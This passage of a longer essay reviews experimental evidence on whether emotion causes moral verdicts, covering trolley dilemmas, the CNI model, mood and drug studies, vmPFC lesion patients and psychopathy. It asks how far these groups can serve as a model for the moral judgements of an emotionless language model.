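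Three years later, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues did compare the two answers within difficult personal dilemmas, in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*. Utilitarian answers went with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area associated with cognitive control. But as Quinlan and Cohen note, they also went with more activity in an area associated with emotion. A study described in *On the Wrong Track* suggests another explanation for such differences. The researchers asked 18 people for their unreflective judgements and called an answer intuitive if at least 13 of them gave it. They then scanned other people judging dilemmas. In some of these, the deontological answer was counterintuitive, such as refusing to tell a lie that would prevent harm. Brain activity depended almost entirely on whether an answer was intuitive. Activity when people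 approved of the push looked very similar to activity when they refused to tell the lie, although the first answer is utilitarian and the second strictly deontological.

In experiments published in 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested the order of events more directly. De Neys (2020) explains the method in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*. Participants answer each dilemma twice. The first time, they have a tight deadline and must keep a complex visual pattern in memory, which leaves them little capacity to deliberate. Then they can reconsider for as long as they like. If people reached the utilitarian answer by overriding an intuition, most of those who ended with that answer should have started with the opposite answer. But in the vast majority of cases, those participants had given the utilitarian answer the first time.

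The lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* report that 84% of final deontological answers matched the person's first answer, and that the share for final utilitarian answers was almost the same. In a pretest with only one answer per dilemma, 85.4% of answers were utilitarian, against 84.5% of final answers in the main study, which suggests that people were not just repeating their first answer to look consistent. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, had already presented evidence that people who give the deontological answer also grasp the utilitarian side intuitively.

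None of this shows that emotion plays no part. A quick answer may or may not be emotional, so the experiments rule out speed as a sign of emotion but don't offer another. Greene has since dropped the claim that the emotional response starts first, but still holds that distinct processes support the two answers. Some evidence does connect utilitarian answers with reasoning. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) argue for the connection using several measures in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*. We can learn something from this about who gives utilitarian answers, but much less about whether horror makes other people reject them.

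### Three reasons for one answer: the CNI model

A more basic flaw of the usual dilemmas is that people can give the same answer for different reasons. They may refuse to push because they respect the norm against killing or just because they are reluctant to do anything, and they may agree because they care about the five or because they see little wrong with killing. *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) defends a method for distinguishing these reasons. The method is named after sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I).

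The method requires four versions of each dilemma. A norm forbids the act in two of them and requires it in the other two. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. The footbridge case could be extended with a version in which a man is lying on the track, where his body would stop the trolley, and a bystander could pull him to safety.

The model describes each answer as the end of a chain of possibilities. With probability C, the consequences settle the answer. If they don't, the norm settles it with probability N. If neither does, the person refrains with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. For a forbidden act whose benefits exceed its costs, the consequences favour acting and the norm opposes it, so

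P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

The first term covers the occasions when the consequences determine the response. The second covers those when neither the consequences nor the norm determines it and the person acts anyway. The equations for the other versions are derived in the same way.

Clara and David are two invented people. Clara cares about both consequences and norms (C = 0.6, N = 0.8, I = 0.5). David cares little about consequences and not at all about norms, and he leans slightly towards action (C = 0.1, N = 0, I = 0.4).

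| Case | P(act) | Clara | David |
|--|--|--|--|
| Push a man to save five people | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Push a man to save an empty truck | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Pull a man off the track, so that the trolley wrecks an empty truck | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Pull a man off the track, so that the trolley kills five people | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.36 | 0.54 |

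On the standard footbridge case, Clara and David are equally likely to say yes, so a researcher who used only that case would call them equally utilitarian. The second row shows that Clara would almost never kill a man to save a truck, while David would do it more often than not.

Researchers calculate the three quantities from the answers. The difference between the first two rows is C, which is 0.6 for Clara and 0.1 for David. The difference between the third row and the first is (1 − C)N. For Clara this is 0.32, and dividing it by 1 − C, or 0.4, gives an N of 0.8. Any of the rows then gives I. Because the model has only three unknowns to account for four observed probabilities, it can fail to fit the data, for instance if the number of lives matters much more when a norm forbids the act than when a norm requires it.

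C and N distinguish the four accounts more finely than a count of approvals does. If Greene is right, a judge who loses emotion should keep a high C while N falls. If Cushman is right and the judge also stops valuing outcomes, C should fall too. A rationalist would expect no change in either. Haidt's account is the hardest to translate into these terms, but a judge with few firm verdicts should presumably show little sensitivity to anything.

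Results from the model have already challenged some interpretations of older experiments. According to the same lecture notes, Gawronski and colleagues found in 2017 that a distracting mental task left sensitivity to consequences unchanged and only strengthened the preference for inaction. This preference may reflect omission bias, the tendency to judge harm by action as worse than equal harm by inaction. Tired or distracted people who refuse to push may therefore be avoiding action of any kind. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to norms but did not change their sensitivity to consequences or their preference for inaction. This is a problem for a theory that ties reasoning to consequences and feeling to norms. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian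 Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which groups of people gave more utilitarian answers than individuals solely because they were more sensitive to consequences. The groups of language models tested in the paper became more utilitarian for other reasons.

Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin object that many participants don't see the norms that the designers built into the dilemmas. Gawronski and colleagues reply that N only describes how answers change between the two kinds of case, not the mental process behind the change. Baron and Goodwin also argue that a preference for inaction can itself express a norm, namely to do no harm. Gawronski and colleagues agree, and accept that the I parameter may reflect either an aversion to causing harm or a bias that has nothing to do with morality. Quinlan and Cohen add that the model doesn't allow for mistakes,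 so someone who tries to save the most lives but misreads the case is scored as if consequences didn't influence them. A low N is therefore a clue that an aversion to killing is missing, but that conclusion needs support from a direct measure or manipulation of emotion.

### Changing emotion in healthy people

The cleanest test of whether emotion causes moral verdicts is to change the emotion and see whether the verdict changes. Many experimenters have done this with disgust. They expose people to a foul smell, a bitter drink or an unpleasant film, then ask them to judge an unrelated act. Psychologists call this disgust incidental because the act being judged didn't cause it. If feelings directly affect verdicts, people should mistake some of this disgust for disapproval and judge the act more harshly.

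Early studies reported that disgust makes people's moral judgements harsher. Landy and Goodwin (2015) then pooled 50 studies, including unpublished ones, and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 54% of disgusted participants judge more harshly than the average participant in the comparison group, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. Disgusting tastes and smells had the strongest effects. But journals tend to publish positive results, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01. They also thought that even 0.11 was an upper limit, because many of the experiments had flaws.

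This is strong evidence against the idea that any passing disgust makes people's moral judgements harsher. It is less relevant to the footbridge case, where the horror comes from imagining the act itself. People may be good at discounting a bad smell and still rely on a feeling that the act provokes.

Experiments with mood have given mixed results. Greene cites Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006), who found that people in a good mood gave more utilitarian answers, perhaps because the mood counteracted their horror. Strohminger and colleagues (2011) found that the kind of good mood matters. Amusement made people more permissive, while moral uplift made them less so. Gawronski and colleagues (2018) applied the CNI model to six experiments with 727 people. Happiness lowered N without affecting C or I, and sadness and anger had no significant effect on any of the three. The drop in N fits Greene's theory,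 but it could also mean that cheerful people pay less attention to rules.

Ziaei, Togha and colleagues (2019), in *The Causal Role of Right Frontopolar Cortex in Moral Judgment*, report that negative emotion also increases utilitarian answers. Their ten healthy participants approved of 45% of the personal harms at the outset, 20% after neutral pictures and 42% after pictures of assaults and war. Approval after the negative pictures was therefore close to its starting level, and the drop after the neutral pictures is the result that needs explaining. With ten people and four personal dilemmas in each round, that drop may well be due to chance.

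A drug experiment tested the emotion in question more directly. Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the activity of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. They compared its effects with those of a placebo and a different drug. On citalopram, volunteers were more likely to call harmful acts forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as in the footbridge case. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game, where a rejection costs the other player money. Both effects were stronger in people with high empathy. Crockett and colleagues concluded that serotonin increases people's aversion to harming others.

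Each person's verdicts depended on what the researchers had given them, so this experiment supports a causal claim about the drug. It is weaker evidence that the drug worked by changing a feeling. Serotonin affects many processes in the brain, and citalopram could have changed how much weight people gave to harm without making them feel more horror. In Cushman's terms, the drug could have lowered the value people assigned to harmful actions, which may or may not involve a feeling. The pattern across dilemmas still counts against a simple rationalist account, since a drug that merely made people more cautious should have affected the impersonal cases too.

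Language can have the opposite effect. Costa and colleagues (2014) gave the switch and footbridge cases to several hundred Spanish and English speakers, in either their native language or a foreign language they had learned. In the footbridge case, 18% of those who read it in their native language chose to push the man, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language. In the switch case, about 80% of both groups chose to divert the trolley. Costa and colleagues suggested that a foreign language provokes less emotion. People usually learn it in classrooms, while they learn their native language amid scoldings, quarrels and affection.

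Later studies disagree about this explanation. Hayakawa and colleagues (2017) used a forerunner of the CNI model in six experiments and concluded that a foreign language weakens people's reaction against breaking moral rules and does not make them deliberate more. Geipel and colleagues (2015) measured emotion directly and found that a foreign language reduced distress in both the switch and footbridge cases but changed verdicts only in the footbridge case. The reduced distress did not account for the changed verdicts. They proposed instead that a foreign language makes social and moral norms harder to bring to mind. If so, verdicts change because people draw less on their knowledge of norms, and a language model could have plenty of that knowledge.

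### How strong the causal evidence is

To show that emotion causes a verdict, an experiment has to change the verdict by changing the emotion. The disgust experiments changed the emotion but hardly changed the verdict. Citalopram changed the verdict, but the evidence that it did so through a feeling is indirect. Using a foreign language changed both, but in the study by Geipel and colleagues the two changes were not connected in the way the emotional explanation requires.

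Emotion probably still plays some part in moral judgement. Heinzelmann and colleagues describe research in which healthy people with stronger skin responses to a dilemma, a sign of arousal, were less willing to endorse harm for the greater good. From this and evidence from people with damage to the vmPFC, a frontal region that links situations to emotional value, they conclude that emotions cause at least some moral judgements. Skin responses alone can't establish this, because people may sweat more at acts they already consider wrong. But together with the drug and mood experiments, they make it likely that an aversion to harming people directly contributes to the refusal to push. The evidence that this aversion has to be felt is much weaker, and these experiments don't suggest that emotion contributes equally to every kind of moral verdict.

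Even a large change in verdicts can leave the majority where it was. In Costa and colleagues' study, 56% of people still refused to push when the dilemma was in a foreign language. A foreign language only dulls emotion, so we can't infer from this figure what someone with no emotion would say, but it does show that most people can still refuse to push when much of their emotion is missing.

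## Compare with patients who have frontal brain damage

Brain damage can change someone's emotions greatly and permanently, whereas a foreign language or a dose of citalopram changes them slightly and briefly. The most relevant patients have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Many keep their intelligence and can still state social rules, but show little guilt, embarrassment or empathy. They still have bodies and feelings, and some lose their tempers easily, so they are not strictly without emotions. But they are the closest human test of how losing much of one's emotion while keeping one's knowledge affects moral judgement.

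### Damasio's patients and somatic markers

The most famous case of frontal damage is Phineas Gage, who survived a penetrating head injury in 1848. In *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Schneider and Koenigs (2017) recount that early case studies of damage to this region described profound disruptions of personality and behaviour. In 1990 the neurologist Antonio Damasio and two colleagues reported that people whose frontal damage had led to sociopathic behaviour lacked the usual bodily response to socially charged pictures. The standard measure of this response is skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes a person sweat slightly. A year later, Saver and Damasio described a patient with the same kind of damage who still had normal access to social knowledge, but this knowledge was apparently not enough to make the patient behave well.

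Damasio's explanation was the somatic marker hypothesis. When someone considers an option, the brain revives a trace of the bodily state that accompanied similar options in the past. This trace, the somatic marker, makes the person more or less inclined to choose the option. If Ana has let a friend down before, the thought of cancelling on Ben might bring back some of that sinking feeling before she has worked out what he stands to lose. Grafman and colleagues (2003) summarise the hypothesis as the claim that these markers curb people's tendencies to seek risk, to be impatient and to be callous. Damage to the vmPFC interferes with the marking.

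The deficit is narrower than a general lack of emotion. When these patients actually lose money, for example, their emotional response can be fairly normal or even exaggerated. But they respond weakly to emotional events they have to infer or imagine, according to Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*. A written dilemma consists entirely of imagined events, so it should show the deficit clearly.

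### Six patients and fifty scenarios

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) carried out the best-known test, in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. They recruited six people whose vmPFC had been damaged on both sides in adulthood. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. All six had impaired skin responses to emotional pictures, and a clinician who did not know the study's hypotheses rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with twelve healthy people and, to check whether any brain damage would have the same effect, with twelve patients whose damage had spared the regions thought to matter for emotion.

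All participants responded to 50 scenarios adapted from Greene's set: 18 with no moral content, 11 impersonal dilemmas such as the switch, and 21 personal dilemmas such as the footbridge. Each scenario ended with a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?" The three groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral or impersonal scenarios. The vmPFC patients said yes to the personal dilemmas more often than either comparison group did.

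Koenigs and colleagues then divided the personal scenarios by how much disagreement they caused. In eight low-conflict scenarios, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the vmPFC patients always refused, and so did the comparison participants in all but one of their answers. The difference between the groups came from the other thirteen, high-conflict scenarios, in which the harm would serve some greater good, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. In each of these thirteen, a larger share of the patients approved than of either comparison group. The patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. For example, if a healthy person had a one-third probability of approving of an act (odds of 1 to 2), a patient's probability would be about 70%.

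Healthy raters found the acts in the low-conflict scenarios just as emotional as those in the high-conflict ones. Patients who felt little horror still rejected abandoning the baby, which suggests that horror isn't all that keeps people from harming others. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit norms, which they still knew. One norm forbids harming people and another favours the greatest overall benefit. The first is enough to decide a case when it alone applies, but when the two conflict, the patients lack the feelings that lead most people to favour the first.

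This result fits Greene's theory better than its rivals. A simple rationalist account predicts no difference on any scenario, and Haidt's model predicts few firm verdicts, but the patients gave many. One could object that "Would you …?" is a question about what someone would do, not what they judge to be right. A patient might consider the push wrong and still expect to do it.

### Replications and a measure of arousal

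Other experiments weaken this objection. *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues, 2007) compared seven Italian patients with twelve healthy people. The patients were more willing to judge personal violations acceptable, and did so more quickly. They answered impersonal and non-moral dilemmas much as the healthy people did.

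Neither team measured what patients felt while they considered the dilemmas. Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues recorded skin conductance to do this in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (2010). Moretto's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive and Affective Processes in Social Actions and Decisions* (2010), gives the details. Eight vmPFC patients, seven patients with damage outside the frontal lobes and eighteen healthy people read each dilemma for 45 seconds, then said whether the act was "appropriate". The vmPFC patients approved of 59% of the personal acts, compared with 32% for the healthy group and 30% for the other patients. All three groups approved of between 51% and 57% of the impersonal acts.

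In both comparison groups, but not in the vmPFC patients, skin conductance rose more before people approved of a personal harm than before they rejected one. Healthy participants with larger responses before approving also approved less often. Moretto and colleagues conclude that the vmPFC lets people anticipate how they would feel about causing the harm, and that this anticipation deters them.

The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive but weak. When Moretto tested whether this difference between the groups was specific to personal dilemmas, the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058) until she adjusted for participants' resting levels (p = 0.026). Arousal was also highest when people went on to approve, so it may partly reflect the strain of a hard decision. Five of the fifteen personal dilemmas were low-conflict cases that almost everyone rejects, so comparing "yes"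 with "no" answers partly means comparing different dilemmas. McGuire and colleagues found the same flaw in Greene's response times.

### Failed attempts and unintended harm

The dilemmas all ask whether to harm one person for the sake of others. Young and colleagues used more ordinary cases and asked people to judge someone else's act. In one example, a woman puts white powder in a friend's coffee. She believes it is either sugar or poison, and she is either right or wrong. This gives four versions: a harmless act, an accident, a failed attempt and a successful poisoning. Nine vmPFC patients, seven patients with other brain damage and eight healthy people read 24 such stories, six of each version, and rated the act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

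The vmPFC patients differed from the other groups only on failed attempts, which they rated as more permissible. All nine rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents, so they judged the woman who poisoned her friend by mistake more harshly than the one who tried to poison her friend and failed. Both comparison groups tended to rate accidents as more permissible, but the difference was not significant.

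The patients knew about the bad intention but gave it too little weight. They rated failed attempts as worse than harmless acts, and accidents as less bad than successful poisonings, which they could not have done without registering what the woman believed. Young and colleagues suggest that because an intention is abstract and has to be inferred, it fails to provoke in the patients the aversion that normally leads people to condemn it, so they judge by the harmless outcome instead. But the researchers did not measure emotion during the task, and five of the nine patients had already taken part in the 2007 study.

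In *Lesion to the vmPFC abolishes intentionality (mis)attribution in the Knobe effect*, Starita, Degni and colleagues (2025) tested 11 patients with vmPFC damage and 23 healthy people. The Knobe effect is the tendency to judge unintended side effects as more intentional when they are harmful than when they are helpful. For example, if a company's programme to raise profits also harms the environment, most people say that its chief executive harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme helps the environment, they are less inclined to call the help intentional. On a scale from 0 to 10, healthy participants rated harmful side effects at 8.7 for intentionality and helpful ones at 6.2. The patients' ratings were 7.0 and 6.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. Weaker emotion may have made the patients' judgements more accurate, since neither kind of side effect was intended.

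Starita and colleagues also asked how morally acceptable each side effect was. Healthy people rated grave harms, such as a gadget that killed babies (1.2 out of 10), as much less acceptable than milder ones, such as a friend's ruined reputation (2.8). The patients rated them almost alike, at 2.5 and 2.9. They still recognised that grave harms were more negative events, so they seem to have kept this information but not used it fully in their moral ratings. This pattern would not have appeared if participants could only answer "right" or "wrong".

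Starita and colleagues attribute both results to blunted emotion. Self-reported arousal supports this explanation, because it rose with the gravity of the event in healthy people but not significantly in the patients. The skin responses fit it less well, because the patients had significantly fewer only in the milder scenarios, where their moral ratings were close to normal. An earlier experiment, which used just two scenarios and yes-or-no answers, had found a normal Knobe effect in vmPFC patients, so Starita and colleagues' finding needs replication.

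### Damage early in life

All the patients described so far grew up with an intact vmPFC. *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (University of Iowa, 2014) describes a study of people whose vmPFC was damaged in childhood or adolescence. Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues used 50 scenarios of the same general kind, and separated low-conflict cases in which the agent breaks a moral rule for his own benefit from those in which he breaks one to benefit others.

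The early-onset group approved of more high-conflict harms than the comparison groups, as patients injured as adults do, but it also approved of more selfish acts. One person thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or to harm an annoying boss. Approval of selfish acts was highest among those injured before the age of five, lower among those injured at school age, and close to normal among those injured as adults. The early-onset patients still approved of most acts such as lying to protect others from injury. The researchers infer that these patients care about other people's welfare but weigh it badly against their own interests.

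Their explanation resembles Cushman's account of learned action values, in that children come to find selfish acts aversive because of how other people react to them. The vmPFC seems necessary for learning this aversion, but less so for retaining it. According to the review *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage before the age of 16 can also lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it.

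### Does less emotion mean more utilitarian answers?

The ultimatum game is the standard counterexample to the claim that people become more utilitarian as their emotions weaken. In the game, as described in *The role of social cognition in decision making* (Frith and Singer, 2008), one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything, so someone who cared only about money would accept any offer. But most people refuse offers of less than about a third of the total, apparently because they resent the unfairness.

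In *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Koenigs and Tranel (2007) found that vmPFC patients refused offers of three dollars or less out of ten more often than the comparison groups did. Blunted emotions should have made them more likely to accept. In *Response to Greene*, Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007) take the two results together as evidence against general emotional blunting, and against the idea that the damage leaves patients guided mainly by reason.

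Koenigs and colleagues had already proposed, in their paper on the dilemmas, that the damage weakens the social emotions that concern other people, which the dilemmas evoke, and also weakens control over anger when someone provokes the patient directly. This is plausible and fits relatives' reports of irritability. The citalopram experiment suggests that the patients may instead have a weaker aversion to harming people. Volunteers on the drug were more likely to condemn emotionally vivid harms and less likely to refuse unfair offers, the opposite of the vmPFC patients on both counts. Refusing an offer takes money from the proposer, so a weaker aversion to harm could explain why the patients both approve of the push and punish the stingy proposer. Neither explanation supports the view that less emotion of any kind produces utilitarian answers.

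Researchers also disagree about what the vmPFC does with emotion. Shenhav and Greene (2014) scanned people while they rated how bad the options in a dilemma felt, compared the options' results, or judged the options all things considered. The vmPFC was most active during the overall judgement, so they concluded that it integrates different values into a single one. Hu and Jiang (2014) disagree in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*. They argue that if the region only integrated signals, damage to it would let the aversion to pushing affect the verdict directly, and patients would refuse to push more often than other people. They propose that the vmPFC first helps to generate an aversion, by checking an option against moral principles, and then adjusts the aversion to the circumstances. Patients would then feel too little aversion to pushing and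 be unable to calm themselves after an unfair offer.

Hu and Jiang's objection assumes that the aversion can affect the verdict without going through the vmPFC. If it can't, damage there would stop the aversion from affecting the verdict, and the integration theory would predict what Koenigs and colleagues found. The missing skin responses suggest that the aversion never fully arises, which supports Hu and Jiang. But a theory in which one region can both create and soften an emotion can explain almost any result after the fact.

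Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region deep in the temporal lobes that supports memory, further complicate the comparison. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave the 50 scenarios from the 2007 study to five such patients and eleven healthy men in London. The patients approved of 34% of the high-conflict harms and the healthy men 65%, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other scenarios. The patients also had stronger skin responses, and most attributed their answers to gut feeling.

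The result seems to fit a pattern in which approval falls as arousal rises. However, the patients' arousal was not specifically a horror of killing, because they were also more aroused by scenarios with no moral content, including one about harvesting turnips. The healthy men commonly pictured the high-conflict scenes in detail and thought about the lives they would save, while the patients tended not to picture them. McCormick and colleagues suggest that without a vivid sense of the consequences, the aversion to killing determines the verdict. If so, a verdict can change because someone imagines less, even when their emotional reactions are intact. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) report in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* that vmPFC patients also have trouble constructing scenes in their minds, so their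 unusual verdicts may not come from emotion alone.

The London figures also show that an approval rate alone cannot identify the type of judge. The six patients in the 2007 study approved of 70.5% of the high-conflict harms on average, which, given the odds ratio of 4.7, implies a rate of about 34% for the healthy people in that study. The healthy Londoners therefore approved about as often as the brain-damaged Iowans, while the London patients approved about as often as the healthy Iowans. Each group of patients still differed from its own comparison group.

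The samples are also tiny. Each experiment on adult damage had between six and eleven vmPFC patients, most of them from Iowa or from one network of Italian researchers. Patients in the 2007 study varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. A burst blood vessel, a common cause of vmPFC damage, can also cut the region's connections to the hippocampus and elsewhere. Larger samples of patients with less specific damage show the same shift towards utilitarian answers. *Atypical moral judgment following traumatic brain injury* (Martins, Faísca and colleagues, 2012) found more such answers to personal dilemmas among 29 people with head injuries than among 41 healthy people. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites similar results for a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. The shift towards approval on high-conflict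 dilemmas is therefore fairly secure, but the evidence for leniency towards failed attempts comes from only nine people.

### The profile to look for in a machine

If a system resembled adults with vmPFC damage, its verdicts would differ from other people's as follows.

| Kind of case | Expected verdict |
|--|--|
| Impersonal dilemma, such as the switch | Approval about as often as other people |
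| Personal harm for a selfish or trivial reason | Firm rejection, as in other people |
| Personal harm that would save several people | Approval more often than other people |
| Accidental harm | About as much condemnation as from other people |
| Failed attempt to harm | More lenient than other people, and more lenient than towards an accident |
| Grave and mild side effects | Disapproval of both, with little difference between them |

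The combination is more informative than any single row. A program that only counted lives would approve of the push, but unlike the patients, it would also condemn an accidental poisoning as severely as a deliberate one. A system that approved of harming an annoying boss would look more like someone with early damage. Healthy samples differ so much that a researcher would have to give the system and a group of people the same scenarios in the same words.

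Even if a system's judgements closely matched those of the patients injured as adults, the two would have different histories. These patients had decades of ordinary emotional life in which to learn that cruelty is wrong, and they kept much of that learning after the damage. Their normal verdicts on selfish harm may therefore depend on emotions they once had. A system that never had emotions and had to learn morality from its own experience might do worse, as the patients injured in early childhood did. But those patients are an imperfect model for a language model, since they had some emotions and learned mainly from what happened to them. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people whose emotions were intact when they worked out what to condemn. It could therefore have moral knowledge like that of the patients injured as adults, without the emotional experience through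 which they learned it.

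## Compare with psychopathy and alexithymia

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder, have shallow emotions, feel little empathy or remorse, and readily manipulate others. These traits usually appear early in life, so psychopaths can't draw on decades of ordinary guilt and sympathy as the patients injured in adulthood could. They are not delusional, and many reason well. Clinicians usually assess the disorder with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, scoring 20 traits from interviews and records for a total of up to 40. Some are emotional or interpersonal traits, such as callousness and glib charm, and others concern an impulsive or criminal way of life.

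A psychopath who hits someone probably knows that it hurts, because psychopaths tend to read other people well. He may fail to see the victim's pain as a reason not to hit them, or he may see the reason and not care. Only the first would be a failure of moral judgement. Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about which is more common.

### Wrong even when the teacher allows it

The moral/conventional task, which grew out of the psychologist Elliot Turiel's research with children, seems well suited to settling this. An interviewer describes a misdeed and asks whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, or if it happened in a place with different rules. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, reports that children as young as three can distinguish what Turiel calls conventions from moral rules. They accept talking in class if the teacher permits it, but say that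 pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says.

In 1995 James Blair gave the task to a small group of psychopathic offenders and compared them with other offenders. The psychopaths failed to draw the distinction. Nerantzi recounts that when Blair and colleagues asked why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry, some psychopaths replied that it isn't socially acceptable. Blair proposed that other people's distress normally triggers an aversive reaction, which teaches children that hurting someone is different from breaking a rule. He thought psychopaths never learn the difference because they lack this reaction.

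The psychopaths' errors don't fit this explanation neatly. If they saw hitting someone as just another breach of the rules, they should have said it was fine with permission. Instead they tended to say that all the acts, including the conventional misdeeds, were wrong even with permission. They were offenders in custody, so they may have been trying to make a good impression by sounding strict. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) adds that the stories had been written for children, and that young people with psychopathic traits make the opposite mistake and call most acts permissible. It is hard to see why the same emotional deficit would produce opposite errors at different ages.

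In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice task in which they had to identify which acts were moral wrongs. The prisoners were told how many of the acts were moral wrongs, to remove any incentive to sound strict by condemning everything. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

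Some components of psychopathy did predict performance, as did IQ. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, prisoners with more of the emotional traits did worse, and the new format made the task easier. Someone who knows how many acts belong in each category can rank them by how strongly people object, then draw the line in the right place. He needs to know how other people react, but he doesn't need to see pain as a reason himself. The 2012 result is good evidence against a general inability to draw the distinction, but a smaller deficit connected with emotion remains possible.

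Shaun Nichols showed that the task measures something other than an understanding of harm. In *Norms with feeling* (2002), he asked people about disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. Spitting in the water injures nobody, but participants distinguished it from ordinary bad manners in the same ways they distinguish moral wrongs. For instance, they tended to think it would be wrong even if the host allowed it. In another experiment, people who were less easily disgusted were more willing to let the host decide.

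Nichols concluded that the distinction depends on both knowing which acts are forbidden and having a feeling that gives some prohibitions a special status. On this account, a system that knew the rules but felt nothing might judge spitting at the table acceptable if the host allowed it. But the other guests would still be disgusted, and a system without feelings could predict their disgust, count it against the act, and conclude, as people usually do, that spitting is wrong even with permission. To show that the participants' own disgust matters, a researcher would need to test an equally disgusting act that nobody else would ever see or hear about.

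### Psychopaths on the footbridge

If psychopaths resemble patients with vmPFC damage, they should approve of pushing the man more often than other people do. Cima and colleagues tested this with 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, and 35 healthy men. All answered 21 of the dilemmas that Greene and Koenigs had used. During a stressful test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths, so there was physiological as well as clinical evidence that their emotions were reduced. Yet all three groups approved of impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and they did not differ significantly on either kind.

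Cima and colleagues argue that these results rule out the view that emotion is necessary for judging such dilemmas. The study was too small to support such a firm conclusion. With groups of 14 and 35, a difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In 8 of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, the psychopaths approved more often on average than the comparison groups, and in four of these the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. Differences of that size could be noise in a sample of 14, or they could be the effect the researchers were looking for.

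The paper's title also claims more than the test supports. The men answered the question "Would you …?", which is about conduct, as it was with the vmPFC patients. A psychopath who wanted to appear harmless could say no. To guard against lying, the researchers also asked how important it is to keep a promise or not to steal, and again found no significant difference between the groups, but a man could hide his callousness in both questionnaires.

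Later studies have produced conflicting results. Koenigs and colleagues reported in 2012 that psychopaths were more likely than others to approve of personal harms (cited in Tovar-Bohórquez, 2026, *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*). A Dutch study by Ronald Rijnders and colleagues found no such difference between 24 psychopathic patients and 28 guards and nurses from the same hospitals (described in Dolan, 2024, *Researchers observe a surprising moral tendency among impulsive psychopaths*). Among the patients, those with more severe psychopathy rejected harm more often, especially when it required physical force and the victim would otherwise have been safe. The researchers suggest that impulsive patients reject such an act at once because it is "too hot".

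The results may conflict partly because psychopathy combines traits with different effects. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that the four groups of traits on the checklist were related to people's answers to dilemmas in contrasting ways. A callous person may approve of the push because he doesn't mind killing, while an impulsive person may refuse before considering the five people it would save. If a study adds these traits into one score, the effects can cancel out.

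The dilemmas may also miss what psychopaths find difficult. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles and don't isolate judgements about causing distress. When the researchers asked members of the public separately about causing fear and causing physical harm, psychopathic traits affected judgements about fear but had little effect on judgements about physical harm. This makes sense if people can learn a rule against injury from others but have to recognise for themselves that frightening someone is cruel.

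*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the CNI model, reports that people with high psychopathy scores are less sensitive to moral norms. It describes a study that asked some American participants whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathic people simply misunderstood society's norms, psychopathy scores should relate equally to both kinds of answer. If they understood the norms but didn't share them, the scores should relate only to the personal answers. The results suggest both explanations are partly right.

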